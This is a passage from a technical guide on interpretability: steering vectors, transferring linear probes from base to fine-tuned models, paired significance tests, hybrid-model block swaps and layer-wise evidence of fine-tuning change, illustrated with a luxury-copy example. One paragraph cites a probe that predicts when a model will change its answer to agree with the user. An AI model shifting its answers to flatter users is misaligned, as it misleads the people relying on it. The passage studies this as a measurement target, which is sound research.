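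### When steering fails

In the same model, the probe was most accurate at layer 32, but steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. The model's output may already be largely determined by layer 32, so changing the task tokens there may come too late to alter it. A team that steered only at the layer where its probe was most accurate could therefore miss a real effect. In the sentiment experiments of Zhang and colleagues, however, steering success followed probe accuracy fairly closely after the fifth layer.

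The strength, α, may also be wrong. A small α may change nothing visible, and a large one can ruin the text before the tone changes. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, every increase in strength made the outputs follow instructions less well. The best direction also varies with context. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would most increase a concept's words in each context. In most of their models, the directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine below 0.2, so one fixed luxury vector may work for only some passages.

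Sometimes none of these adjustments helps. Gilg and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen-3.5-122B, where the probe's correlation was even higher, at 0.95. The largest steering effect across six layers was 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering hardly increased it. This was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, which may make it harder to steer with a single vector. Redundancy could also weaken steering, if later blocks read the information from copies that the steering didn't change.

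### When steering succeeds too easily

A successful experiment shows that the output responds to a change the researcher made, but the model may never make such a change itself. In an earlier constructed example, the luxury and plain averages were 4 units apart along the direction between them, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group. Adding 4 units moves a typical plain passage to the luxury average, while adding 12 moves it more than five standard deviations past that average, where there are probably no real passages. Luxurious output at that strength would be weak evidence of how the model normally produces luxury copy.

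A loss of fluency is one warning sign that steering is shifting probability to words the model was unlikely to use. Shafran and Geva found that, while the text stayed fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the increase in probability went to words already among the model's most likely 2.5%. In Llama and Mistral, steering moved much probability to other words only at strengths that made the text clearly less fluent. Gemma and Qwen mostly kept to their likely words even at such strengths, so the sign is not reliable in every model.

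The matched pairs allow a more natural test. Let x be a plain description's activation at the final full stop, and y that of its luxury version. The team can give the plain description the luxury version's position along v:

x′ = x + ((y − x)·v)v

The model produced this position by itself, although its combination with the rest of x may still be unusual. Gilg and colleagues avoided that problem at the edited token by transplanting whole activations. They took the activation at the end of a prompt and put it into the same prompt with the two tasks in reverse order. Doing this at all layers reversed the choice in 57% of cases. But a whole activation contains more than one concept. For luxury tone, a transplant could also carry over the luxury version's formality and rhythm, so the team would need to compare it with the swap along v alone.

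## How to compare probes between a base model and its fine-tuned version

Suppose the company has fine-tuned its model on luxury copy and wants to know what changed at layer 20. The team can run the same 480 passages through both models and save the activations. Both models must receive exactly the same tokens, because a difference in the prompt could be mistaken for a difference between the models. If the fine-tuned model normally uses a chat format, with markers around the user's message, the team should leave the markers out for both models, as Tsatsos did when comparing base models with their successors.

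### Four measurements

With the passages, layer and token position held fixed, there are four things to measure.

1. Train a separate probe on each model, and compare their accuracy and AUC on the 120 test passages. These are the models' own probes, and they show how readable the tone is in each.
2. Apply the base model's probe to the fine-tuned model's activations without retraining it. This transferred probe keeps the base model's weights and offset, and also the means and standard deviations used to standardise the activations.
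3. Compute the difference of means in each model and the angle θ between the two directions.
4. Run neutral text, such as recipes and weather reports, through both models, and compute how far the activations move along the base model's luxury direction.

If v is the base model's difference of means, scaled to length 1, the fourth measurement is

movement = average of (fine-tuned activation − base activation)·v

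A positive value means that the fine-tuned model's activations lie further towards luxury even when the text has nothing to do with it.

There are two ways to standardise activations for a transferred probe. Tsatsos kept the base model's standardisation, which tests whether an existing probe would still work if someone swapped the model. Laubrock standardised each model's activations with that model's own statistics, which removes shifts and changes of scale, so that only the direction matters. Laubrock also transferred probes from the base model to the fine-tuned one and from the fine-tuned model to the base, and averaged the two losses.

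The angle between the two probe directions is meaningful only if both are expressed in the same coordinates. Tsatsos divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. Without this step, a few coordinates with very large values dominated the result, and the cosine for one pair of models ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out.

Using the same passages for both models also reduces the sampling error described earlier. If fine-tuning left the model unchanged, the angle between the two probe directions would be exactly 0 with the same passages, but could be 38 degrees with two independent samples. Some error remains when the models differ, so the team should still measure it by resampling.

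In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) demonstrate a good way to measure the movement on neutral text. They averaged the difference between fine-tuned and base activations over 10,000 unrelated texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. They suspect that a model trained only on texts with a common theme can lower its training loss by representing that theme all the time. This would likely apply to a model trained only on luxury copy.

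Movement towards luxury should be compared with movement along other directions. If the average difference between the two models' activations has a length of 6, its component along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions would typically be about 6/64, or 0.09. A movement of 1 towards luxury would be far larger. Other concept directions, such as formality, give a stricter comparison, because fine-tuning may shift activations along many meaningful directions at once.

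### What the patterns mean

In an earlier constructed example, the luxury and plain means were 4 units apart, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in each group. If the groups are normally distributed, the base model's probe has an accuracy of 91% and an AUC of 0.97. The table shows how four possible outcomes of fine-tuning would affect the measurements.

| Change at layer 20 | Fine-tuned model's own probe | Transferred probe, accuracy | Transferred probe, AUC | Angle | Movement of neutral text |
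|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 0.97 | 0° | 0 |
| The luxury direction turns by 60° | 91% | 75% | 0.83 | 60° | 0 |
| Every activation shifts 2 units towards luxury | 91% | 75% | 0.97 | 0° | 2 |
| The gap between the means grows to 5 units | 95% | 95% | 0.99 | 0° | 0 |

If probes trained separately on each model do equally well, but the base model's probe ranks passages badly when applied to the fine-tuned model, the tone is as readable as before but in a different direction. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) reports an extreme case in BERT. The study used small neural networks rather than linear probes to predict categories such as "food" or "organization" for words in context. At layer 11, the probes scored 0.835 on the original model. After the researchers fine-tuned BERT to label parts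 of speech, the old probes scored 0.072, while retrained ones scored 0.735. Someone who tested only the old probes would have concluded that fine-tuning had destroyed the information.

A uniform shift of 2 units lowers the transferred probe's accuracy as much as the 60-degree turn does, but leaves its AUC unchanged. The shift puts the average plain passage exactly on the old boundary, so the probe mislabels half of the plain passages. Because the passages keep the same ranking, moving the threshold by 2 units fully restores the probe's accuracy.

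The team should set the new threshold by running the fine-tuned model on the kind of text the probe will classify. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) transferred probes between language models and found that a threshold set on harmless prompts from one collection gave too many false alarms on another.

If a probe trained on the fine-tuned model is more accurate than one trained on the base model, the tone has become easier for a linear probe to read. The activations for texts with and without the tone may have moved further apart, or they may vary less within each group. They don't necessarily contain more information about the tone, since a nonlinear classifier might have read it equally well before fine-tuning.

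The patterns can also occur together. To separate a shift from a wider gap, the team can compute the average movement of the luxury passages and of the plain passages separately. Subtracting the plain average from the luxury average gives exactly the change in the difference of means. If the luxury passages move 2.5 units along v and the plain ones 1.5, the midpoint between the two groups has shifted by 2 units and the gap has grown by 1. *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (Khayatan, Shukor and colleagues) uses similar averages, called concept shift vectors, for models that process both images and text.

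### What a rotation costs

Let the luxury and plain means in the fine-tuned model be a distance D apart along the unit vector v′, and let each group have the same standard deviation s in every direction. A transferred difference-of-means probe scores passages along the base model's direction v. Along v, the means are only

D(v′·v) = D cos θ

apart, while the standard deviation is still s. The transferred probe's class separation, which is the distance between the means divided by the standard deviation, is therefore D cos θ / s. The fine-tuned model's own probe gets D/s. So the transferred probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation, other things being equal. At 30 degrees that is 0.87, and at 60 degrees it is 0.5.

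A small rotation therefore lowers the transferred probe's accuracy only slightly. In the constructed example, a rotation of 30 degrees lowers it from 91% to 88%, a difference of about four of the 120 test passages. A team that measured only this accuracy could easily miss the rotation.

Tsatsos derives the same formula but treats it as a reference point, because real activations vary much more in some directions than others. If the successor's activations vary little along the probe's direction, the probe can keep more than cos θ, as happened on average with the distilled models in that study.

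The formula is also less suitable for a logistic probe, which can lose accuracy even when the luxury direction doesn't rotate. In the two-number example from an earlier section, the best classifier had weights (1, −0.8) because subtracting the second number cancelled some of the noise in the first. Suppose fine-tuning reduces the correlation between the numbers from 0.8 to 0 and changes nothing else. Subtracting the second number now adds noise, so the old classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 65%. The angle between the two models' luxury directions is 0, and a difference-of-means probe scores 69% both before and after fine-tuning.

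Alpman and Altun's results are consistent with this. To compare models from different families, they first had to fit a rotation from one model's activations to the other's, using 600 unlabelled sentences. Transferred difference-of-means probes then matched or beat transferred logistic probes on all four main tasks. On a set of safe and unsafe prompts, the difference-of-means probe had an AUC of 0.97 and the logistic probe had 0.91. A base model and its fine-tuned version normally need no such mapping, but it is still sensible to transfer both kinds of probe. If only the logistic probe fails, the noise has probably changed more than the concept.

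### Testing a difference in accuracy

The first section's constructed example had 109 correct labels for the base model and 112 for the fine-tuned one, which is too small a difference to interpret. Suppose the difference is larger:

| | Fine-tuned model's probe right | Fine-tuned model's probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's probe right | 104 | 2 |
| Base model's probe wrong | 10 | 4 |

Accuracy rises from 106 of 120 (88%) to 114 of 120 (95%). Since both probes label the same passages, the 108 on which they are both right or both wrong say nothing about which is better. The exact paired test uses only the other 12. If the probes were equally good, each of those passages would be equally likely to favour either of them, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 is

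p = 2 × (1 + 12 + 66) / 2¹² = 158/4,096 ≈ 0.04

where 1, 12 and 66 are the numbers of ways to choose zero, one or two passages out of 12.

A p-value of 0.04 at layer 20 would be modest evidence of a change if the team had chosen that layer in advance. If it tested all 32 layers and picked this one, the result could easily be luck. A Bonferroni correction requires p to be below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. Laubrock uses the Holm correction, which applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value and is less strict for the rest. Both corrections are probably too strict here because neighbouring layers share most of their activations, but 0.04 is still far above 0.0016.

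The test set is also too small. The base model's probe mislabelled only 14 passages. Even if the fine-tuned model's probe had labelled all 14 correctly and still mislabelled the other 2, p would be 0.004, which is also not significant after the correction.

The p-value is valid only if the passages are independent, and they aren't, because each product has one luxury and one plain description. If fine-tuning changes how the model represents a particular sofa, the change may affect both of its descriptions. Suppose the 10 passages in the fine-tuned model's favour come from five products, and the 2 against it come from one other product. Counting products instead of passages gives a split of 5 to 1 and a p-value of 0.22. If the 12 passages come from 12 different products, p remains 0.04. Laubrock resamples whole groups of related texts, and the luxury team could resample products in the same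 way.

Products in the same category may resemble each other too, and three categories are too few for a test at the category level. The team could instead train 12 probes, each tested on a different category and trained on the other 11. But any two of these probes would share 10 training categories, so their results would not be independent either. Tsatsos had a similar problem with eight groups of prompts, and relied instead on agreement across four model families and on a second data set.

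The test also doesn't show whether another fine-tuning run would give the same result. To check that, the team would need several runs with different random seeds. They would also need a control model fine-tuned on the same amount of plain product descriptions. If the control's probe improves as much, the cause may be training on product descriptions in general.

### Where the change is visible and where the weights changed

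The residual stream carries earlier changes forward, so all four measurements can show a change at layer 20 even if fine-tuning did not change block 20. A plot of the angle by depth therefore shows where a change is visible, but the cause may lie anywhere before that point.

The simplest way to find which weights fine-tuning changed is to compare the two models' weights directly. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measures the change in each block as the square root of the summed squared changes in its four attention matrices. This measure omits the feed-forward matrices, so it would miss part of the change in a model whose fine-tuning updated them. For a LoRA model, the change in each matrix is the product BA of two smaller matrices. Measuring B and A separately would be misleading, because doubling B and halving A leaves the product the same.

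A large weight change may be unrelated to tone. For example, it might make the model end each description with the company's slogan. To find which weights cause an effect, one can build hybrid models with some blocks from the base model and some from the fine-tuned one.

Suppose the activations at layer 20 have shifted 2 units towards luxury. The team runs the neutral text again, using blocks 1 to 8 from the fine-tuned model and blocks 9 to 20 from the base model. If the activations at layer 20 still shift by 1.6 units, changes in the first eight blocks are enough to produce most of the shift.

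#### Four combinations

The same method can locate a change in the output. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, splits both models at one layer and runs all four combinations of early and late blocks. For luxury tone, the output could be F, the log-probability of a luxury continuation minus that of a plain one. Constructed results for a split after block 20 might be:

| Blocks 1–20 | Blocks 21–32 | F |
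|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | −3.0 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | −2.0 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −1.5 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 2.0 |

Switching from the base model's late blocks to the fine-tuned ones raises F by 1 when the early blocks come from the base model, and by 3.5 when they come from the fine-tuned model. The difference of 2.5 is the interaction, which means the late changes work mainly in combination with the early ones. A team that tested the late blocks only inside the fine-tuned model would have attributed the whole 3.5 to the late blocks alone.

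Zhou found that the effect of a fine-tuned model's late blocks sometimes depends on changes to its early blocks, but not always. The late blocks of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for mathematics, worked about equally well with either model's early blocks. They raised the score of the fine-tuned model's preferred word by 3.43 after the base model's early blocks and by 3.28 after their own. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the average increase was 0.76 with the base model's early blocks and 2.44 with the instruction-tuned model's, so most of the effect depended on the changes to the early blocks.

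#### Swapping only some tokens or components

Laubrock also replaced activations at selected tokens, such as those in the text or in the question after it. In the luxury example, the team could give the fine-tuned model the base model's activations for the product description only, or for the instruction that follows. This would help show whether fine-tuning changed how the model represents the description or what it does afterwards.

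*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) swaps only the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. Swapping them in a band of middle layers transferred between 0.61 and 0.73 of the difference in behaviour between two checkpoints. As a control, the researchers swapped the patterns in random sets of six layers outside those they had linked to the behaviour, and this always transferred less than 0.3. The control suggests that the middle layers' larger effect wasn't due only to the number of layers swapped.

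Hybrid models need other checks too. A hybrid built entirely from one model's blocks should reproduce that model's results, and a mixed hybrid should still predict ordinary text well. Laubrock ran both checks and also tested the swaps on a task that both models already did equally well. Even a hybrid that passes these checks can produce combinations of activations that neither model would produce by itself.

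A swap is also uninformative if the two models barely differ on the chosen output. In one example from Zhao, Gong and colleagues, replacing the first or last fifth of the base model's blocks lowered its score on a knowledge test by 0.001 or 0.002, while replacing middle blocks raised it by 0.003. They report a similar pattern across models and tasks, but differences this small can't reliably show which blocks matter on their own. The luxury team should choose an output on which the two models clearly differ.

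### When accuracy is already near its maximum

If the base model's probe labels 118 of the 120 passages correctly, the fine-tuned model's probe can label at most two more correctly, and p can't fall below 0.5. Harder test passages, such as those with misleading vocabulary, would leave more room for improvement.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, June 2026) introduced another option, a measure called fragility. After training a probe, you add random noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the test activations. The critical noise is the smallest σ, from a fixed list such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, at which the probe's accuracy falls below 60%. A representation with a low critical noise is fragile.

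For a probe whose weights have length 1, the noise adds σ² to the variance of the score. If the group means are D apart with a standard deviation of s, accuracy becomes

Φ(D / (2√(s² + σ²)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose D is 8 in the base model and 12 in the fine-tuned one, and s is 1.5 in both. Both probes would label nearly all 120 passages correctly. But accuracy falls to 60% at a noise of 15.7 in the base model and 23.6 in the fine-tuned one, so fragility detects a change that accuracy misses.

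The critical noise also responds to changes in scale. If fine-tuning only made every activation 1.5 times as long, D would be 12 and s would be 2.25. The critical noise would again be about 23.6, although the groups would overlap as much as before. Reblitz-Richardson found this problem when comparing layers. In one small model, later layers seemed to tolerate about seven times as much noise as early ones. Dividing each layer's activations by their typical size reduced that ratio to about two. The same correction is necessary when comparing two models at one layer, unless their activations are the same size.

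Reblitz-Richardson measured critical noise in three LoRA fine-tuned versions of one model. One was trained on fairy tales and fables, one on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on a non-moral control text by Darwin. Probes that separated moral from neutral sentences ended with nearly the same accuracy in all three versions (74%, 75% and 75%), but the average critical noise was 7.38 for the tales, 5.63 for the moral statements and 6.94 for the control.

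Part of that difference came from scale, because the model trained on moral statements had activations about 10% smaller. A more precise calculation that corrected for scale gave it a critical noise of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. The 95% interval for the difference from the model trained on tales was 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero. This experiment shows that fragility can differ when accuracy doesn't, but because accuracies were only 75%, it doesn't test the measure near the accuracy ceiling, where a luxury team would most need it.

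### Recognising a tone and preparing to write in it

The luxury probe uses the model's activations at the full stop that ends a finished passage, so it tests whether the model recognises the tone of text it has received. The company fine-tuned the model to produce that tone. A model could recognise luxury copy equally well before and after fine-tuning, even if its own writing changed completely.

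To study writing, the team would need activations from the end of a request such as "Describe this watch", before the first word of the answer. They would label each request by the tone of the answer that follows. This makes the comparison harder because the two models may answer the same request in different tones, giving it two different labels.

Alpman and Altun trained a logistic probe to predict whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user. The probe had an AUC of 0.82 on that model and 0.62 when transferred to another. Part of the drop occurred because the two models changed their answers in different cases, so even a perfect probe for one would have made mistakes on the other.

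If the fine-tuned model writes in a luxury tone whatever the request, the team has no plain answers to contrast with the luxury ones and can't train a probe for luxury writing on that model. The team could ask explicitly for plain copy, but if the model complies for only 2 of 60 products, that is still too few examples. The team can instead train the probe on the base model, using requests for luxury copy and requests for plain copy, and apply it to the fine-tuned model. If nearly every request then scores as luxury, that would fit the model's behaviour, although a uniform shift in its activations unrelated to writing could produce the same scores.

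If the plain group consists of the base model's activations and the luxury group consists of the fine-tuned model's, a probe could reach 100% accuracy by detecting any consistent difference between the two models, including one unrelated to tone.

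## Which layers fine-tuning changes, according to the evidence

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's late layers most, and there is fairly strong evidence that the model keeps most of what it already encoded. The larger change in late layers doesn't show that the new skill is located there, and the amount of change depends heavily on how one measures it.

### Early evidence from BERT and small models

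In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant et al. (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer model BERT separately on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and parsing the grammatical links between words. After fine-tuning, they trained new probes for eight kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech. No probe score fell by more than 2.9 points, and one rose by 4.4 after fine-tuning on parsing. A BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below the original, so fine-tuning had erased very little of this information.

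One study measured how much fine-tuning changed each layer by computing the cosine between the activations of every pair in a set of 5,000 tokens, before and after fine-tuning. If a layer is unchanged, the two sets of cosines have a correlation of 1. After training on sentence inference, the correlation was 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. Training on question answering left the layers up to 7 largely unchanged, while training on parsing changed the model from layer 4 or 5 onwards.

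Merchant and colleagues also froze the lower layers and trained only the rest. Sentence inference hardly suffered unless they also froze the last two layers, but question answering became clearly worse when three or fewer layers could change. This is better evidence about the skill itself because it shows how many layers are enough to learn it.

In the BERT study by Zhao and colleagues, the old probes failed at layer 11 after part-of-speech training, but their performance fell less after sentiment or paraphrase training. This may be because sentiment and paraphrase training use BERT's output at a single special token, while part-of-speech training uses the output at every word. Retrained probes lost very little performance after sentiment training and improved slightly after paraphrase training. In the lower layers, even the old probes worked about as well as before.

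In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied a case where they knew exactly what the model had learned. They trained a small transformer to count letters in a string, mostly the letter "a", and then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding 1.

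The model apparently kept its ability to count "a" after it was fine-tuned to count "b". When the fine-tuning used a low learning rate, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made the model count "a" again, and linear probes could still read the number of "a"s from its activations. Jain and colleagues call this kind of small change on top of an existing ability a "wrapper". The probes did worse when the learning rate was a tenth of the pretraining rate instead of a hundredth and the model had rarely counted "b" before, so how well the old ability is preserved depends partly on the learning rate.

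They also took models that could write children's stories with plot twists and fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. Probes could still detect twists in the activations, especially after training at the lower rate. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, between 44% and 88% of the models' stories contained one, compared with 31% for a model whose pretraining had included no twists. These figures overstate the recovery for a few of the models, which had never really stopped writing twists. Before retraining, the share of stories with twists ranged from 12% to 69% across the models.

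### Larger changes towards the output

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) provides the most systematic measurements of how the effects of fine-tuning vary with depth. It covers 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, including two that are not transformers, Mamba and RWKV. Billa ran the same 290 inputs through each model before and after training and compared the activations at seven depths.

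The main measure is the Procrustes distance. To compute it, one centres both sets of activations, scales them to the same overall size, rotates one set to match the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining distance. The result is 0 if the sets differ only by a rotation and about 1.41 if they are unrelated. Billa fitted a straight line to the seven distances, and a positive slope means that the change tends to grow towards the output.

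The slope was positive in 189 of the 190 runs without a special control on update sizes. Some of those runs favoured late change by design, for example by freezing the lower half of the model, but the slope was also positive in the runs that used LoRA or the same learning rate in every layer. The slope can be positive even when another layer changed more than the last one. In one run on Pythia-160m, the fitted slope was 0.42, although the distance rose from 0.13 near the input to 1.18 at 40% of the depth and then fell to 0.57 at the last layer.

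Late layers may change more simply because they receive larger updates. Training computes the error at the output and passes it backwards, and the signal can weaken on the way. Merchant and colleagues had already suggested this explanation. To test it, Billa rescaled every layer's update after each training step to 0.1% of the size of that layer's weights. The direction of each update stayed the same. These are the slopes after training on next-word prediction, the objective closest to fine-tuning on luxury copy:

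| Model | Ordinary updates | Equal updates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.174 | 0.265 |

The pattern vanished in the small Pythia model, weakened in two models and strengthened in the other three. Among the small models, the design of the blocks seemed to matter. The slopes held up better in GPT-2 and OPT, where each block's attention step feeds into its second step, than in CodeGen and Pythia, where the two steps run in parallel. At 1.3 to 1.4 billion parameters the order reversed, with a larger slope for Pythia than for OPT, but two models at that size are too few to establish a rule.

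Billa also trained models with SimCSE, a method that teaches them to give different sentences clearly different activations. Under the equal-update control, the SimCSE slope vanished or turned negative in all four small decoder models (GPT-2, OPT, CodeGen and Pythia). Billa's explanation is that the early layers receive almost no training signal from SimCSE, so enlarging their updates mostly adds noise. A slope that vanishes under this control may therefore reflect artificial changes in early layers as well as smaller changes in late ones.

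These results undermine the inference that late layers hold the new skill because they change most. In Pythia-160m, the concentration of change in late layers after next-word training seems to have come from the sizes of the updates. Where the slope remains, update size can't fully explain it. But changes also add up along the residual stream, so later activations could differ more even if every block contributed equally to the skill.

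A more direct test is to restrict which layers can change. Billa trained only the top layers of two models and recorded how many they needed to come within 5% of the loss from full fine-tuning. On its original training objective, Mamba needed 2 of its 24 layers, while BERT needed 6 of 12. With SimCSE, both models needed all their layers. Whether the last few layers are enough therefore depends on the task and the model. In a related test, spreading LoRA updates over all layers usually gave a lower loss than concentrating them in the layers that had changed most.

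Layer 20 of a 32-layer model is 62.5% of the way through, close to 60%, one of the depths Billa measured. After ordinary next-word training, the Procrustes distance at 60% depth was 9% of the last layer's in GPT-2 medium, 14% in OPT-125m and 34% in Pythia-160m. That training used Wikipedia sentences, which are probably closer to the models' original data than luxury copy would be.

### Rotation with almost no loss of accuracy

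The Procrustes distance ignores any rotation of the whole activation space, but such a rotation could make a transferred probe fail. Tsatsos measured both the rotation and the probe's performance. The study used four base models and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a "distilled" reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its R1 model.

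The probes separated 200 unsafe prompts from 250 safe ones that often contained the same alarming words. In this table, the angle is the rotation of the difference of means between the base model and its successor:

| Base model | AUC on the base model | AUC on the distilled model | Angle | AUC on the chat model | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
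| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The AUC of the transferred probes changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the directions had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The angle did not predict the change in AUC. Qwen2.5-14B's chat model had one of the smallest rotations but the largest change in AUC, a gain. On a second collection of prompts, not used to train the probes, the AUC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

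Probes trained on the successors did slightly better than the base probes did on the base models, by 0.003 to 0.052, so both kinds of fine-tuning left the distinction at least as readable as before. Probes transferred to the distilled models did better on average than the cos θ rule predicts. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose own probe had an AUC of 0.881, the rule predicts about 0.83, but the transferred probe reached 0.875. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's score.

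The rotation appeared at every layer of every model. Tsatsos transferred a difference-of-means probe at each layer, and the largest drop in AUC was 0.030, at layer 24 of the distilled Llama model.

#### Do unrelated directions turn as much?

Tsatsos tested whether the 30-degree rotation meant that distillation had specifically altered how the models represent harm. The test used 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. Most of the controls came from the 35 ways to divide the eight groups of prompts into two sets of four.

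Under distillation, the safety direction turned more than all 35 of those controls in three model families and less than all of them in the fourth, but the margins were only about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length turned more than the safety direction in every family. Rotations of this size therefore seem to be a general effect of distillation.

If the luxury direction at layer 20 turns by 30 degrees, the luxury team should make the same comparison by measuring how far the directions for passage length and product group (such as furniture versus jewellery) turn. If those directions also turn by 30 degrees, the fine-tuning has changed the layer broadly, and the angle is not evidence of a change specific to luxury.

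#### What survived the transfer

A probe can also transfer well because it relies on words or phrasing that remain easy to detect. The probes' advantage over text-only classifiers was smallest for Llama on the second collection, where the probe had an AUC of 0.669 and the best text-only classifier had 0.640. Much of what transferred there may have been sensitivity to alarming language. A luxury probe that relied on the word "exquisite" could transfer just as well.

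Distillation degraded the probes' thresholds more than their rankings. With the default threshold, the base probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Distillation changed the AUC on the collection containing these prompts by at most 0.042, so it probably shifted the scores as a whole.

Other evidence on transfer is more mixed. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) found that linear probes trained on base models sometimes worked on the instruction-tuned versions, but did worse for some subjects, such as political figures.

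### Similar activations but different features

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared activations directly with the cosine and then again after splitting them into features with a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers c, most of which are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from that list. In the basic version,

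c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training chooses M and b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ cᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation x̂, and the second penalises using many features at once. Each row of M is a feature's direction. Because training uses no labels, someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

Chopra fine-tuned a version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters and 26 layers on four separate tasks. The starting model had already had instruction training, so this is a comparison before and after further fine-tuning rather than with a raw base model. The autoencoders came from the model before this fine-tuning and stayed fixed. The largest ones split each activation of 1,152 numbers into 262,144 features. These are the cosines between the vectors before and after fine-tuning:

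| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Maths problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Both measures show a larger change at layer 22, but they give different sizes for it. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation changes from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine between the two is 99/101, or about 0.98, because the first coordinate is much larger than the second. If one feature measures how far the second coordinate is above zero and another measures how far it is below zero, the feature vector changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the cosine between the two is 0.

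Two vectors with a cosine of 0.96 can also differ substantially. If they have equal length, they differ by 28% of that length. In the constructed example from earlier sections, activations typically lie about 20 units from their average, so a 28% difference would be at least about 5.6 units, more than the 4 units between the luxury and plain means. Fine-tuning could therefore remove the whole luxury distinction without lowering the cosine below 0.96.

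The feature measure may instead overstate the divergence. The autoencoders set a feature to exactly zero unless it passes a threshold, so a small change in the activation can switch it on or off. Adding random changes of the same size to the activations and recomputing the cosine would show how much of the divergence comes from this switching.

Chopra also found that a single direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation between tokens in how the activations changed at layer 7, compared with 17% to 33% at layer 22. A luxury direction chosen in advance would probably miss more of the change in a late layer than in an early one.

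Chopra's claim that safety training mainly affects early layers has weaker support. It rests on a count of 30 disrupted features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The method listed ten features for each unusually disruptive direction, so these counts reflect only three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Safety training, like every other task, changed layer 22 more than layer 7 when measured by the features' cosine similarity.

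According to Tsatsos's summary, *Feature drift* (2026), by Galichin and colleagues, applied autoencoders from base models to chat models in three model families. The autoencoders reconstructed the chat models' activations 7% to 8% worse. Their features remained relevant but responded in different patterns, so a feature that tracked luxury tone before fine-tuning might respond to other text afterward.

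In the narrow fine-tuning study from the previous section, Minder, Dumas and colleagues found readable traces of the training subject even in activations for unrelated text. Merchant and colleagues found much smaller changes on Wikipedia sentences than on text from the fine-tuning task. Both findings can be true because Merchant and colleagues compared the similarities between pairs of tokens, which a small shift shared by all tokens could leave nearly unchanged. Minder and colleagues averaged over thousands of texts, which brings out that kind of shift. Their narrower training data may also have contributed to the difference.

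### Twelve advertising styles

Blackwell described the closest published experiment to the luxury example in an article in the newsletter *The Pattern Holds*, with figures corrected in March 2026. Blackwell trained a single LoRA on 1,200 synthetic pieces of advertising copy in 12 styles, including "old-money luxury", legal boilerplate, fitness motivation and whimsical copy for children. The experiment used sparse autoencoders rather than probes and examined only layers 16 and 22 of one 28-layer model.

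Blackwell measured how many times better a fine-tuned model's own autoencoder reconstructed its activations than the base model's autoencoder did. For a model fine-tuned on advertising copy, the median ratio on text outside the training set was 6.4 at layer 16 and 7.7 at layer 22. In an earlier experiment with a LoRA trained on Marcus Aurelius, the ratios were 5.2 and 5.0. Only the advertising model fits the usual pattern of larger changes in later layers. The autoencoders had five times as many features as training examples, so differences this small may depend on how well each autoencoder happened to train.

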